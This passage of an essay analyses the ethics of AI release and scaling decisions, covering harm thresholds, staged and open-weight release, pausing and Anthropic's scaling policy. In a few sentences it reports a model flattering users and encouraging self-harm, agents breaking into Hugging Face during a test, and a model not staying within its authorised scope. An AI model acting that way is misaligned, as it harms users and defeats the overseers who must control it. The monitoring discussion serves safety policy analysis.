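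The ex post view avoids these problems but seems far too strict. Nearly every large building project kills someone, and a contractualist who counted only the final outcomes might have to forbid a bridge that saved millions of people a few minutes each. *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh 2020) attributes to the philosopher Michael Otsuka a version in which the strength of a complaint is proportional to the chance that somebody will die. This version also gives odd results. With two users, the chance of a death is 2 in a million and the complaint is worth $20, less than the $30 benefit. With ten users, the complaint is worth $100, so the developer must refuse them all, although each person's prospects have not changed.

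Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. This seems sensible for a developer, which can often estimate both, but the developer would still have to decide how to weigh them.

### Losses too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines 1,000 torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the current flowing through 1,000 victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but all the presses together cause agony. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if its own effect on each person is imperceptible.

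Junk messages are a milder example. If AI-written junk wastes 30 seconds a day for each of 100 million people, together they lose about 833,000 hours a day. A developer that dismisses each person's loss as too small to count will record no harm. It should add up the losses before deciding whether the total matters.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that many apparently harmless contributions carry a small chance of causing a large harm. If a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25, most customers have no effect on the next order. But each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered. An expected-harm calculation handles such cases well. If a hospital's security team can stop 20 attacks a month, the calculation should include the chance that a release leads to a twenty-first attack.

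Kagan thinks Parfit's case works the same way, because a victim who kept reporting how much it hurt would have to change her answer at some point. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replies that there may be no single press at which the pain gets worse. If she is right, someone who calculates the effect of each press can miss the harm.

Another approach is to measure contributions by share. In one of Unruh's cases, Anna releases waste into a river, and her contribution to the harm is her waste divided by all the waste in the water. A developer whose model wrote a tenth of the junk messages would similarly be responsible for three of the 30 seconds. Shares add up to the whole harm, which makes them useful for assigning responsibility, but they are less useful for choosing a release option because senders might switch to another model if the developer withheld its own.

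### When a user does the harm

If a user commits fraud with a model, the harm depends on the user's own choice. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) discuss the philosopher Warren Quinn's suggestion that the stronger reason against doing harm should not apply when a harm is remote from someone's action and more directly traceable to another person's wrongdoing.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject this suggestion with the case of an arms trader. A brutal dictator wants to buy weapons to murder civilians, and will buy them from a competitor if the trader refuses. Selling seems wrong even though refusing would save nobody. Their explanation is that the trader who sells takes an active part in the harm. If they are right, a developer cannot always justify a sale by showing that its marginal risk is zero.

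A developer usually knows less than the arms trader, because it can predict that some users will commit crimes but not which ones. Unruh doesn't think this removes responsibility. She imagines someone pouring an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually become poisonous. The stronger reason against doing harm still applies, even if the person orders somebody else to pour it. On her account, a harm counts if it is reasonably foreseeable or follows directly from the act, so misuse that a developer predicts from its own tests would count.

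Whether the developer causes, enables or merely allows a harm depends on what it provides:

- If a hosted model writes ransomware for a gang, the developer's computers do part of the work, so it comes close to causing the harm.
- If the gang runs published weights on its own machines, the developer enables the attack by supplying the tool.
- If the gang uses another company's model and the developer has withheld a tool that would have stopped the attack, it merely allows the harm.

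The margin multiplies harm that a developer causes or enables, but not harm that it only allows. Enabled harm should arguably count somewhat less than caused harm, but a large difference would be a mistake, because a developer could then make its plan look less harmful by publishing the weights of a dangerous model instead of hosting it.

### The paralysis argument

If a person is responsible for harms that pass through other people's choices, ordinary acts start to look very dangerous. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the usual asymmetries between harming and helping would require people to do as little as possible. They find this absurd, and treat it as a reason to doubt the asymmetries. Southan, in *Summary*, divides the argument into six assumptions:

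1. Doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm.
2. Reasons against harming someone are stronger than reasons for providing a benefit of the same size.
3. Providing a benefit is no better than allowing it. Someone with one vial of medicine should not use it to save one person if another rescuer could use it to save five.
4. Most of what matters about an act is its indirect effects over the long run. Driving to a shop slightly delays other drivers, which changes when some of them conceive children, and therefore which children are born. Those children will hurt some people and help others, as will their descendants.
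5. Nobody has reason to expect the unforeseen benefits to be much larger than the unforeseen harms.
6. A person who stays still merely allows whatever happens in the distant future.

Suppose that, in expectation, driving to the shop eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. With a margin of 2, the deaths count as 2,000 and the lives saved as 1,000, so the trip would need to do some foreseeable good worth 1,000 lives. In general, if the unforeseen harms and benefits both equal E, the foreseeable benefit must exceed

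(k − 1) × E

No trip to the shop could achieve that. A person who stays at home avoids the problem because they only allow the deaths that follow. Releasing a widely used model would change far more lives than one car journey, so the argument would apply to it even more strongly.

One reply is that people can ignore consequences they cannot foresee. In response, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button that gives whoever presses it a modest benefit but has a tiny chance of killing one person. A rule that lets the person ignore this chance because it falls below some cutoff would also let them ignore an equal chance of killing a million people. This gives developers a good reason not to dismiss a risk solely because its probability is below a fixed cutoff.

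MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future, since large enough benefits could justify the accompanying harms. A developer could then justify almost any release by claiming that its model will benefit humanity for thousands of years, and nobody could check that claim in time.

Whether the presumption leads to paralysis depends on how a developer measures harm. If the developer compares the expected number of deaths under each option, unforeseeable deaths cancel out because they are equally likely either way. They don't cancel out under the formula from Richens and colleagues, which counts a loss for everyone who does worse than under the default and does not subtract other people's gains.

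### Unruh's reply and the people whose risk rises

In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) answers the paralysis argument with her principle about prior risk. She illustrates it in her thesis with a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge. If Ann puts the rock there, she endangers drivers who were safe before. If she replaces a rock already there with an identical one, a different driver may be hit, but nobody's risk has increased. Driving to the shop is like replacing the rock, because it is just as likely to save a particular person 200 years from now as to kill them.

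This answer is convincing, but it doesn't help a developer deal with foreseeable misuse. In the earlier example, a release lowered the risk for bank customers by 2 in 10,000 and raised it by the same amount for hospital patients. If there are nine million customers and one million patients, the customers avoid 1,800 losses and the patients suffer 200 more. On Unruh's view, the 200 losses still need the stronger justification, and the release passes only if k is below 9. With five million people in each group, it would fail at any margin.

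Unruh's view is stricter than it first appears, because of how she answers an objection from MacAskill and Mogensen. They describe a community considering buying an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever necessary to save a greater number of passengers. The ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival, but buying it still seems wrong. Unruh agrees, because the ambulance raises people's risk of being run over. On her view, a company whose product causes one type of cancer and prevents another similarly does harm, even if the two effects balance.

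This affects the town where a release made everyone less likely to die overall but more likely to die in an attack. On the thesis version of Unruh's view, the margin therefore still applies, and a margin of 4 blocks the release even though everyone in the town would choose it. Defenders of the presumption who want to exempt the town need a different reason, such as the ex ante contractualist's point that nobody there has a complaint.

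Whether a model appears to increase risk also depends on how broadly the risk is described. A model might raise the risk from ransomware but reduce phishing enough to leave the total risk from cybercrime unchanged. A developer could choose whichever description suited its plan, so it should set the risk categories before it sees the results.

### Young workers and AI

One possible diffuse harm is the loss of jobs to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence that AI was displacing workers across the whole economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

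A 19% gap is measured relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that one in five of these young workers lost a job. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed ones would be down by about 11%. Part of the gap could also come from jobs that employers never advertised.

AI may not have caused the gap. According to a Brookings review, studies of this kind look for a correlation between measures of each occupation's exposure to AI and employment data. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates instead. Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and employers may hire fewer beginners if nobody is in the office to train them.

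Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tested this explanation in an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which put the gap at 16%. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and occupations suited to remote work. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could still explain part of it. A more direct test would compare remote jobs that AI can do with remote jobs that it cannot, and then make the same comparison among in-person jobs.

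A developer could include this evidence in an estimate of expected harm. Suppose a million young people would have had jobs in exposed occupations without the gap, so the gap is 190,000 jobs. If there is a 50% chance that AI explains all of it, the expected loss is 95,000 jobs, and a developer with a tenth of the market would be responsible for 9,500 of them by market share. The developer would also have to decide whether the graduates had been harmed. On the counterfactual account they had, because they are worse off than they would have been. Unruh counts people as harmed if they lose well-being they had or are in a bad state, which might exclude a graduate who was never hired but is managing well enough.

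Even a good estimate of job losses would be little help in choosing a release option. Trusted access keeps out criminals, but a law-abiding employer that wants to hire fewer graduates would pass the identity checks. Withholding one new model might also save very few jobs if employers could do the same work with models already on sale.

The evidence is more useful for choosing between products. In the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of helping people do it. If two versions of a product were equally useful to customers, a developer could treat the one that helps junior staff as less harmful than the one that replaces them. A hiring subsidy funded by a levy on all developers would reach young workers whichever model their employers used, but only a government could introduce such a scheme.

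## Uncertain harms and staged release

A developer has some basis for estimating job losses, such as payroll records. It has much less evidence about rare disasters such as an attack with a home-made virus, and estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand. Suppose a wider release would prevent 50 deaths a year, and estimates of the deaths it would cause run from 1 to 1,000. The release would pass even a test requiring benefits to be at least ten times the harms if the lowest estimate is right, but would fail a plain cost-benefit test if the highest is right. Arguing about how to define "clearly outweigh" doesn't help when the estimates are this far apart.

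The developer may not know which option is least harmful. Suppose it can either release a filtered version of a biology model to the public or give an unfiltered version to 5,000 vetted laboratories. Three experts estimate the deaths each option would cause in a year.

| Expert | Filtered, for the public | Unfiltered, for vetted laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 10 |
| C | 200 | 1,000 |
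| Average | 90 | 337 |

Two of the three experts think the laboratories are the safer choice, but filtered public access has the lower average harm estimate. If the developer trusts the experts equally, the least-harm presumption starts from public access. That ranking depends on expert C, who may be worried that a laboratory will leak the model. Without C, the average is 35 for public access and 5.5 for the laboratories, so the presumption starts from the laboratories.

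### Limits on probability

Instead of estimating death tolls, a developer could forbid any release with more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for such limits. In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop each skier only by shooting him. The marksman thinks it is permissible to shoot a would-be murderer but never an innocent person, and he isn't sure whether the skiers know they will kill anyone.

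Suppose he may shoot if the chance of killing an innocent person is no more than 5%, and each skier has a 3% chance of being innocent. He may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%

so he may not shoot both. Two AI releases that each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe are likewise acceptable one at a time but not as a pair. After 23 such releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is just over half.

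A developer can also get below a limit by dividing up the risk of a single release. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes two commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing civilians. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people in it, while Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. If the commanders may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%, Doris may fire and Boris may not, because each of her buildings has only a 0.2% chance of being hit. A developer could do the same by listing attacks on hospitals, power stations and waterworks separately.

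In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) offer one reply to the problem of the skiers. They argue that moral constraints protect individual people, and a pair of skiers is not an extra person with a claim of its own, so if the marksman respects each skier's claim, he does nothing further wrong by shooting both. This reply works well for the skiers, who each face one shot, but less well for AI, because the same people are exposed to one release after another. For example, a hospital patient who has lived through 23 risky releases can complain about the total risk to her.

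Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, also judges each choice separately. Suppose the marksman could kill both skiers with one bullet. If the marksman could also shoot them one at a time, Tarsney counts the single shot as two choices and allows it. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, Tarsney counts it as one choice and forbids it. He calls this result extremely counterintuitive. By the same reasoning, a developer could publish two risky models together only if it could have published them separately.

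Critics also object that any limit is arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a 5% risk is acceptable and a 5.1% risk is not. Tarsney has an answer for simple cases. In one example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Tarsney treats keeping a promise as better than any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one as worse than any ordinary loss. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, helping your friend is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so you have no good reason to choose the game. Below 50%, this argument does not apply.

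The 50% limit has a principled basis, but Tarsney accepts that it looks far too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person. He offers it as a minimum standard that other principles could tighten. A developer deciding whether to risk a catastrophe would need a much lower limit, which his argument does not provide.

### What a better rule would have to do

Barrington sets out five conditions that a rule for risky choices should meet. He illustrates them with a man called Gary, who has an absolute duty not to kill and is deciding how to get to work.

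| Condition | Gary's choice |
|---|---|
| No benefit can justify a large enough risk | He may not drive a very unsafe car, however useful the trip |
| Benefits can justify a small enough risk | He may drive a well-maintained car, although staying at home is safer |
| Worse harms count for more | He should avoid a car whose crash would launch the world's nuclear weapons, even if it is no more likely to crash |
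| Differences in probability matter even when the risks are small | He should prefer a self-driving car that is safer still and costs no more |
| More important duties come first | He should pay an extra dollar to drive a car that saves a life by removing carbon from the air |

Barrington finds that four existing theories each fail at least one condition. A rule that ignores small probabilities fails the fourth condition, because Gary would see no difference between a safe car and an even safer one. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, avoid that problem by capping the total value of lesser goods, so that no number of cured headaches can outweigh a life. Barrington objects that if the value of saving lives is similarly capped, saving another life adds very little value once the total is close to the cap. If Gary's trip to work will save five million people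 whichever car he takes, saving one more can be worth less than a dollar.

The least-harm presumption meets the second, third and fourth conditions. It fails the first because a large enough benefit can override any fixed margin k. It also fails the last if enough small conveniences can outweigh a death.

Under Barrington's own rule, Gary first discards any option whose expected violation of his duties is too large, whatever its benefits, and then picks the best of the rest. In Barrington's example, killing one person scores −10 million and the limit is −1,000, so Gary may take up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person, but only a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing two. A developer could likewise discard every option above a limit on expected deaths and apply the presumption to the rest. The presumption would then meet the first condition.

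A limit on expected deaths also treats Boris and Doris alike, since each test has an expected death toll of 0.4. But it doesn't solve the problem of the skiers, because two releases can each stay below the limit and exceed it together. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, suggests making the rule stricter for anyone who has already taken some risk, which in effect gives a developer a risk budget. If the budget is a 5% chance of catastrophe and the first release uses 3%, the next may add only about 2.1%.

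A risk budget would have to cover the whole industry, because ten releases by one company and one release by each of ten companies can expose the public to the same risk. Separate company budgets would not protect people, so somebody would have to keep a single account for all companies. The budget would also have to renew periodically, or it would eventually forbid every release that carried any risk.

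In 2022 Barrington left open what to do when every option is over the limit. In his 2023 version, he answers this by rounding each option's expected score. If two options score −2,300 and −2,400 and the developer rounds to the nearest 1,000, they tie at −2,000, and the developer picks the one with the better overall consequences. If they score −2,400 and −9,000, the developer has to take the smaller risk. The result therefore depends on how coarsely the developer rounds, which somebody also has to choose. D'Alessandro notes that no theory of this kind has yet won wide acceptance.

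### A trial that leaves the question open

Better evidence would ease some of these problems, but it is hard to get. A randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026, tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped with laboratory work. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it, or roughly four people against five if the two groups were about the same size.

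The trial also estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at an individual task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Too few people in either group succeeded on the main outcome to show which. Even if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would probably not have detected the effect.

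Given this result, the three rules require different levels of benefit to justify release. Suppose novices without AI would cause 10 deaths a year in expectation, and a release would multiply this by the trial's estimate for a single task. The central estimate of 1.4 means 4 extra deaths a year, the top of the interval means about 16, and the bottom means fewer deaths than without the release. A cost-benefit analyst who uses the central estimate would release the model if the benefits are worth more than 4 lives. Under the presumption with a margin of 2, the benefits must be worth more than 8 lives. If the developer must also use the pessimistic end of the range, as HSE might expect of an employer, the benefits must be worth more than 32 lives.

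A supporter of precaution doesn't need proof that AI helps, and would keep the precautionary classifications that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2025 because the trial does not rule out a large effect. Brooks, who wants regulators to act only on evidence that reaches a minimum level, could cite the same trial as a reason not to restrict anything.

When an attack requires several tasks, fairly modest uncertainty about each one can lead to estimates for the whole attack that differ by orders of magnitude. If an attacker had to complete five tasks and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the whole attack would be 5.4 times as likely to succeed. At the two ends of the interval, it would be about a fifth as likely or more than 120 times as likely to succeed. The top figure is unrealistic, because a chance of success can't exceed 100% and the main outcome gave no sign of such a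 large effect.

The models in the trial are also much weaker than those that developers released in 2026. No comparable laboratory trial of the newer models seems to have appeared.

### What a first stage is worth

A developer that can't get good evidence about harms before a release may be able to get it by releasing in stages. It gives a small group access, studies what happens, and then decides whether to let in more people.

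Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model is safe enough for the public and a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Public release gains 30 units if the model is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous. Restricted access gains 3 units and does no harm, but it delays public release, which cuts the later gain from 30 units to 25.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Public release now | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 | 4 |
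| Restricted access first, which always reveals the danger | 3 + 0.8 × 25 | 23 |
| Restricted access first, which reveals it half the time | 3 + 0.8 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 | 13 |

Most of the advantage comes from being able to change the decision. If the developer planned to release the model publicly whatever it learned, the first stage would be worth only 3 units minus the loss from the delay. In this example, though, the stage doesn't have to be very reliable to be better than immediate public release. It only has to catch more than one dangerous model in 20.

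The least-harm presumption is stricter. Suppose the developer could also keep access restricted for good and gain only the 3 units. Widening access after the first stage adds 20 units of expected benefit and, if the stage catches half of the dangerous models, 10 units of expected harm. With a margin of 2, the added benefit must be more than twice the added harm, so the plan narrowly fails. It passes if the stage catches more than half. Under maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes, the developer may widen access only if the stage catches every dangerous model.

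In practice, the first stage of a release can miss serious risks. If 1,000 people use a model and nobody causes a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 incidents per 1,000 users, which would mean 300,000 incidents among 100 million users. Vetted users are also less likely than criminals to attempt anything harmful, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what the public would do. During the first stage, the developer needs to pay skilled testers to attack the model and also watch how ordinary customers use it.

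A stage can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in ten safe models, the developer would lose another 2 units on average. That loss is small in this example but would be large if the model could save many lives.

### Why open weights come last

Even an immediate public release can leave room to correct a mistake if the developer hosts the model. In the example, suppose the developer notices the danger and withdraws the model after a tenth of the damage. The plan is then worth

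0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22

instead of 4. If the developer had published the weights, it would learn the same thing but could do little about it, and the plan would still be worth 4.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

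Developers can still release open weights as the last stage of a release. Casper and colleagues list staged deployment among the main technical tools for managing the risks of open models, because partial access lets a developer notice unexpected uses and change its plans before publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open models in tiers, as evidence accumulates that they can control the risks. They warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, since models keep getting more capable.

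But hosted access doesn't show what people will do once they can alter a model, so a developer that plans to publish weights also has to test altered versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can also try to limit the danger by filtering harmful material out of the training data, which makes harmful knowledge harder to add later. Casper and colleagues report mixed results. In some studies, filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective.

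Waiting is also useful only for a limited time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a developer keeps a model restricted for two years, others may have published something similar long before it decides whether to release its own. The delay would still have prevented some harm until then, and defenders could have used the time to prepare.

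### From GPT-2 to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that was very weak by today's standards. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a small version in February and larger ones over the following months. It published the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It could have missed some, because people who misuse a published model don't have to tell anyone. A nine-month delay was still a small drawback compared with the value of finding out, even if the fear was exaggerated, as is sometimes said. The example above also suggests that a cautious first stage is often the right choice even when the model turns out to be safe.

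Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was so good at hacking that defenders who got it first could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This approach is close to Commey's preferred option, except that Commey's plan ends with publishing the weights. Anthropic has since become more cautious about general release, and in November it paused general release of new advanced models.

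OpenAI staged GPT-6 Astra by ability as well as by user, holding back the strongest cyber features from most customers. Staging by ability is a sensible way to limit delays, since someone who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't need to wait for the results of a hacking test. The few days planned between release to vetted organisations and release to ordinary paying customers were much less useful as a test. They might have been enough to notice a fault that affected many users, but not a fraud that victims take weeks to discover.

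In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Internal use was the first stage, and it apparently revealed the problem before any customer had the model. Trusted access would have been a poor substitute, because checking a customer's identity does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, so outsiders cannot easily tell how serious the problem was or whether the company would have shelved the release over a less obvious one.

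### Who gets in first

Critics of restricted access object that it favours the firms a developer selects. A large bank with early access to a hacking model can repair its software before criminals get similar tools. A smaller rival without access stays exposed and may lose customers to the bank. The developer may also prefer to give access to its best customers or business partners, and it has little reason to end a stage that lets it charge a few firms a high price. Open models avoid this problem because the developer doesn't have to select anyone.

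The objection is a good reason to change how developers choose the first users, but a weak reason to skip the first stage. The developer should count a bank's unfair advantage as a harm in the comparison, but that harm is usually easier to correct than the release of a dangerous model, and some of it is avoidable. The developer could require early users to report any flaws they find in widely used software to its maintainers, so that the bank's rivals get the repairs too. It could reserve places for organisations that are badly exposed and can't pay much, such as hospitals with old software. It could also publish its selection criteria and a date by which it will either widen access or explain why not.

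These measures would work better if someone other than the developer enforced them. In its Daybreak programme, for example, OpenAI both sells access and decides which applicants get it.

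## Whether the presumption can guide scaling

Staged release helps with a model that a developer already has, but the least-harm presumption is harder to apply to the decision whether to train a more capable one. The least harmful release option is usually easy to identify, since fewer criminals can misuse a model that fewer people can reach. When deciding whether to train, however, a developer may not know if stopping would do less harm than continuing.

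### Five options in training

A developer that is worried about a training run can:

- continue as planned with its existing safeguards
- continue under stronger monitoring, so that staff or software can catch a model taking unauthorised actions and stop it
- slow down, for example by training smaller models first or waiting longer between models
- pause until it has met certain conditions
- abandon the model, or stop training more capable models altogether

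The cost of stronger monitoring is the easiest of these to estimate. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. As an illustration, suppose the models' computing costs $200 million, so monitoring costs $40 million, and that monitoring would prevent $25 million of expected harm. A cost-benefit analyst would reject the monitoring. Under a presumption with a margin of 2, the developer could skip it only if that saved more than $50 million, twice the expected harm, so the developer has to pay for the monitoring.

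Pausing, slowing down and abandoning are harder to compare, partly because a pause in training does not affect models that already exist. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which a pause in training alone would not have prevented. After the break-in, OpenAI also stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access.

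The harm from a new model also depends on what the developer does with it later. Suppose the model would do 2 units of harm during testing, then 1 more under trusted access or 100 more with open weights. If there is a 10% chance that the developer eventually publishes the weights, and it otherwise sticks to trusted access, the expected harm of training is

2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.9

If the developer could reliably commit to trusted access, the figure would fall to 3. A dependable release rule therefore makes training less harmful too, though it doesn't help if someone steals the weights.

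### When a pause moves work to rivals

Rivals make the comparison harder still. Suppose a developer pauses, and rivals take on a fraction d of the work it gives up. Their work is m times as harmful as the developer's would have been. If the forgone work would have done H units of harm, the rivals' extra work does d × m × H. Pausing therefore reduces harm only while

d × m < 1

If d is 0.8 and m is 1.5, the product is 1.2, so pausing raises harm by 20%. These figures and those in the table below are invented.

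When pausing is the less harmful option, the presumption starts from it, and the developer may continue only if the benefits clear the margin. Let B be the benefit of the forgone work, and assume that rivals' work is just as beneficial as the developer's. Continuing then adds (1 − d) × B of benefit and (1 − d × m) × H of harm, so the developer may continue only if

(1 − d) × B > k × (1 − d × m) × H

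| d | m | d × m | Effect of pausing on harm | Benefit needed to continue, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | Falls by 100% | More than 2 × H |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Falls by 25% | More than 1 × H |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Falls by 20% | More than 2 × H |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Rises by 20% | None, because continuing is less harmful |

Losing work to rivals does not by itself justify scaling. If rivals are as careful as the developer, they take over its benefits and harms in the same proportion, so its benefits must still be more than twice its harms, whether d is 0 or 0.8. Counting only the harms that rivals take over would again measure benefits and harms against different baselines.

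When d × m exceeds 1, continuing is the less harmful option, and anyone who wants a pause has to justify it. If d is 0.8, this happens when m exceeds 1.25. Nobody can estimate m that precisely, so two honest people could disagree about who has the burden of proof.

The model also leaves out what the developer does during the pause. Suppose the developer's work does 100 units of harm a year, and a pause of about five weeks removes a tenth of that. If d × m is 1.2, the pause prevents 10 units of harm but adds 12. But if the developer spends those weeks building safeguards that cut the harm of its remaining work by 5%, it prevents another 4.5 units, and total harm is 2.5 units lower than it would be without the pause. A pause with a clear purpose can therefore be worthwhile even when d × m is above 1.

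### What anyone knows about d and m

Nobody appears to have measured either number. There is some evidence that pausing harms the company that does it. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that its pause hurt it competitively, and Eadicicco reported that Amodei called Anthropic's setbacks in launching models "costly delays". But a company can fall behind without its rivals doing any extra work. If they would have trained the same models anyway, d is zero.

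The length of the pause probably matters a great deal. Rivals that already use nearly all their chips can't do much more in two weeks. Over two years, they could buy more chips, hire the developer's staff and win over its customers and investors. Researchers could test this by checking whether rivals started larger runs, or started them earlier, after the pauses of 2026.

There is just as little evidence about m, and each company has a reason to think well of itself. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But Axios also reported that every major AI laboratory had recently disclosed cyber incidents, so no company can assume that its rivals are much more dangerous.

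Rival developers can't all be right that the others are worse. If developer B's work is 1.5 times as harmful as developer A's, then A's is only two thirds as harmful as B's. With d at 0.8, a pause by A raises harm by 20%, but a pause by B cuts it by about 47%. The least careful developer can't use this argument to justify continuing, as long as rivals take on no more work than it gives up. A developer that drops safeguards to keep up with careless rivals becomes more like them, which lowers m and weakens its case for continuing.

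Continuing may also make rivals go faster. Amodei defends a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push others to adopt them. He thinks this works better when that company leads, but accepts that its lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right about the race to superintelligence, a pause by the leader might slow its rivals, which would make d negative.

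With so little evidence, a developer that wants to continue can always say that d is 0.9 and m is 2. It should therefore publish its estimates before it needs them and use the same ones for every decision. An outside evaluator with access to several companies could estimate m much better than any single company can.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, set out if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company had to have certain safeguards in place, and it would pause if it couldn't get them ready in time. GovAI quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This was a precautionary ceiling that no benefit could justify exceeding, although the policy had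 always contained an escape clause about competitors.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause and the progressively stricter safeguards for future models. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect against theft by well-equipped states, but does not promise to provide that protection alone. The company kept the safeguards it already had.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected capability thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial it supported also had ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the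 time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some safeguards that later thresholds might require looked impossible for one company to build.

According to GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. If the company had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

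Anthropic now aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1*, 2026). This is cost-benefit analysis with a margin of 1. In each risk report, the company must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why, but it does not have to compare continuing with slowing down or pausing.

Stricter rules apply when Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low. It must then report:

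- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits there are in keeping its models available or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company, must both approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. This is a sensible protection, because the most convenient argument for continuing becomes the hardest to use. But the approvers are still part of Anthropic's own governance, and they don't have to estimate anything like d or m.

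The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. These conditions fit the displacement model well, because d should be low when Anthropic has a clear lead and m should be low when all its competitors are careful.

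However, the commitments apply only when there is strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic expects it will often lack. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lacked similar ones, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. In effect, when the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, Anthropic now defaults to weaker safeguards instead of strong ones.

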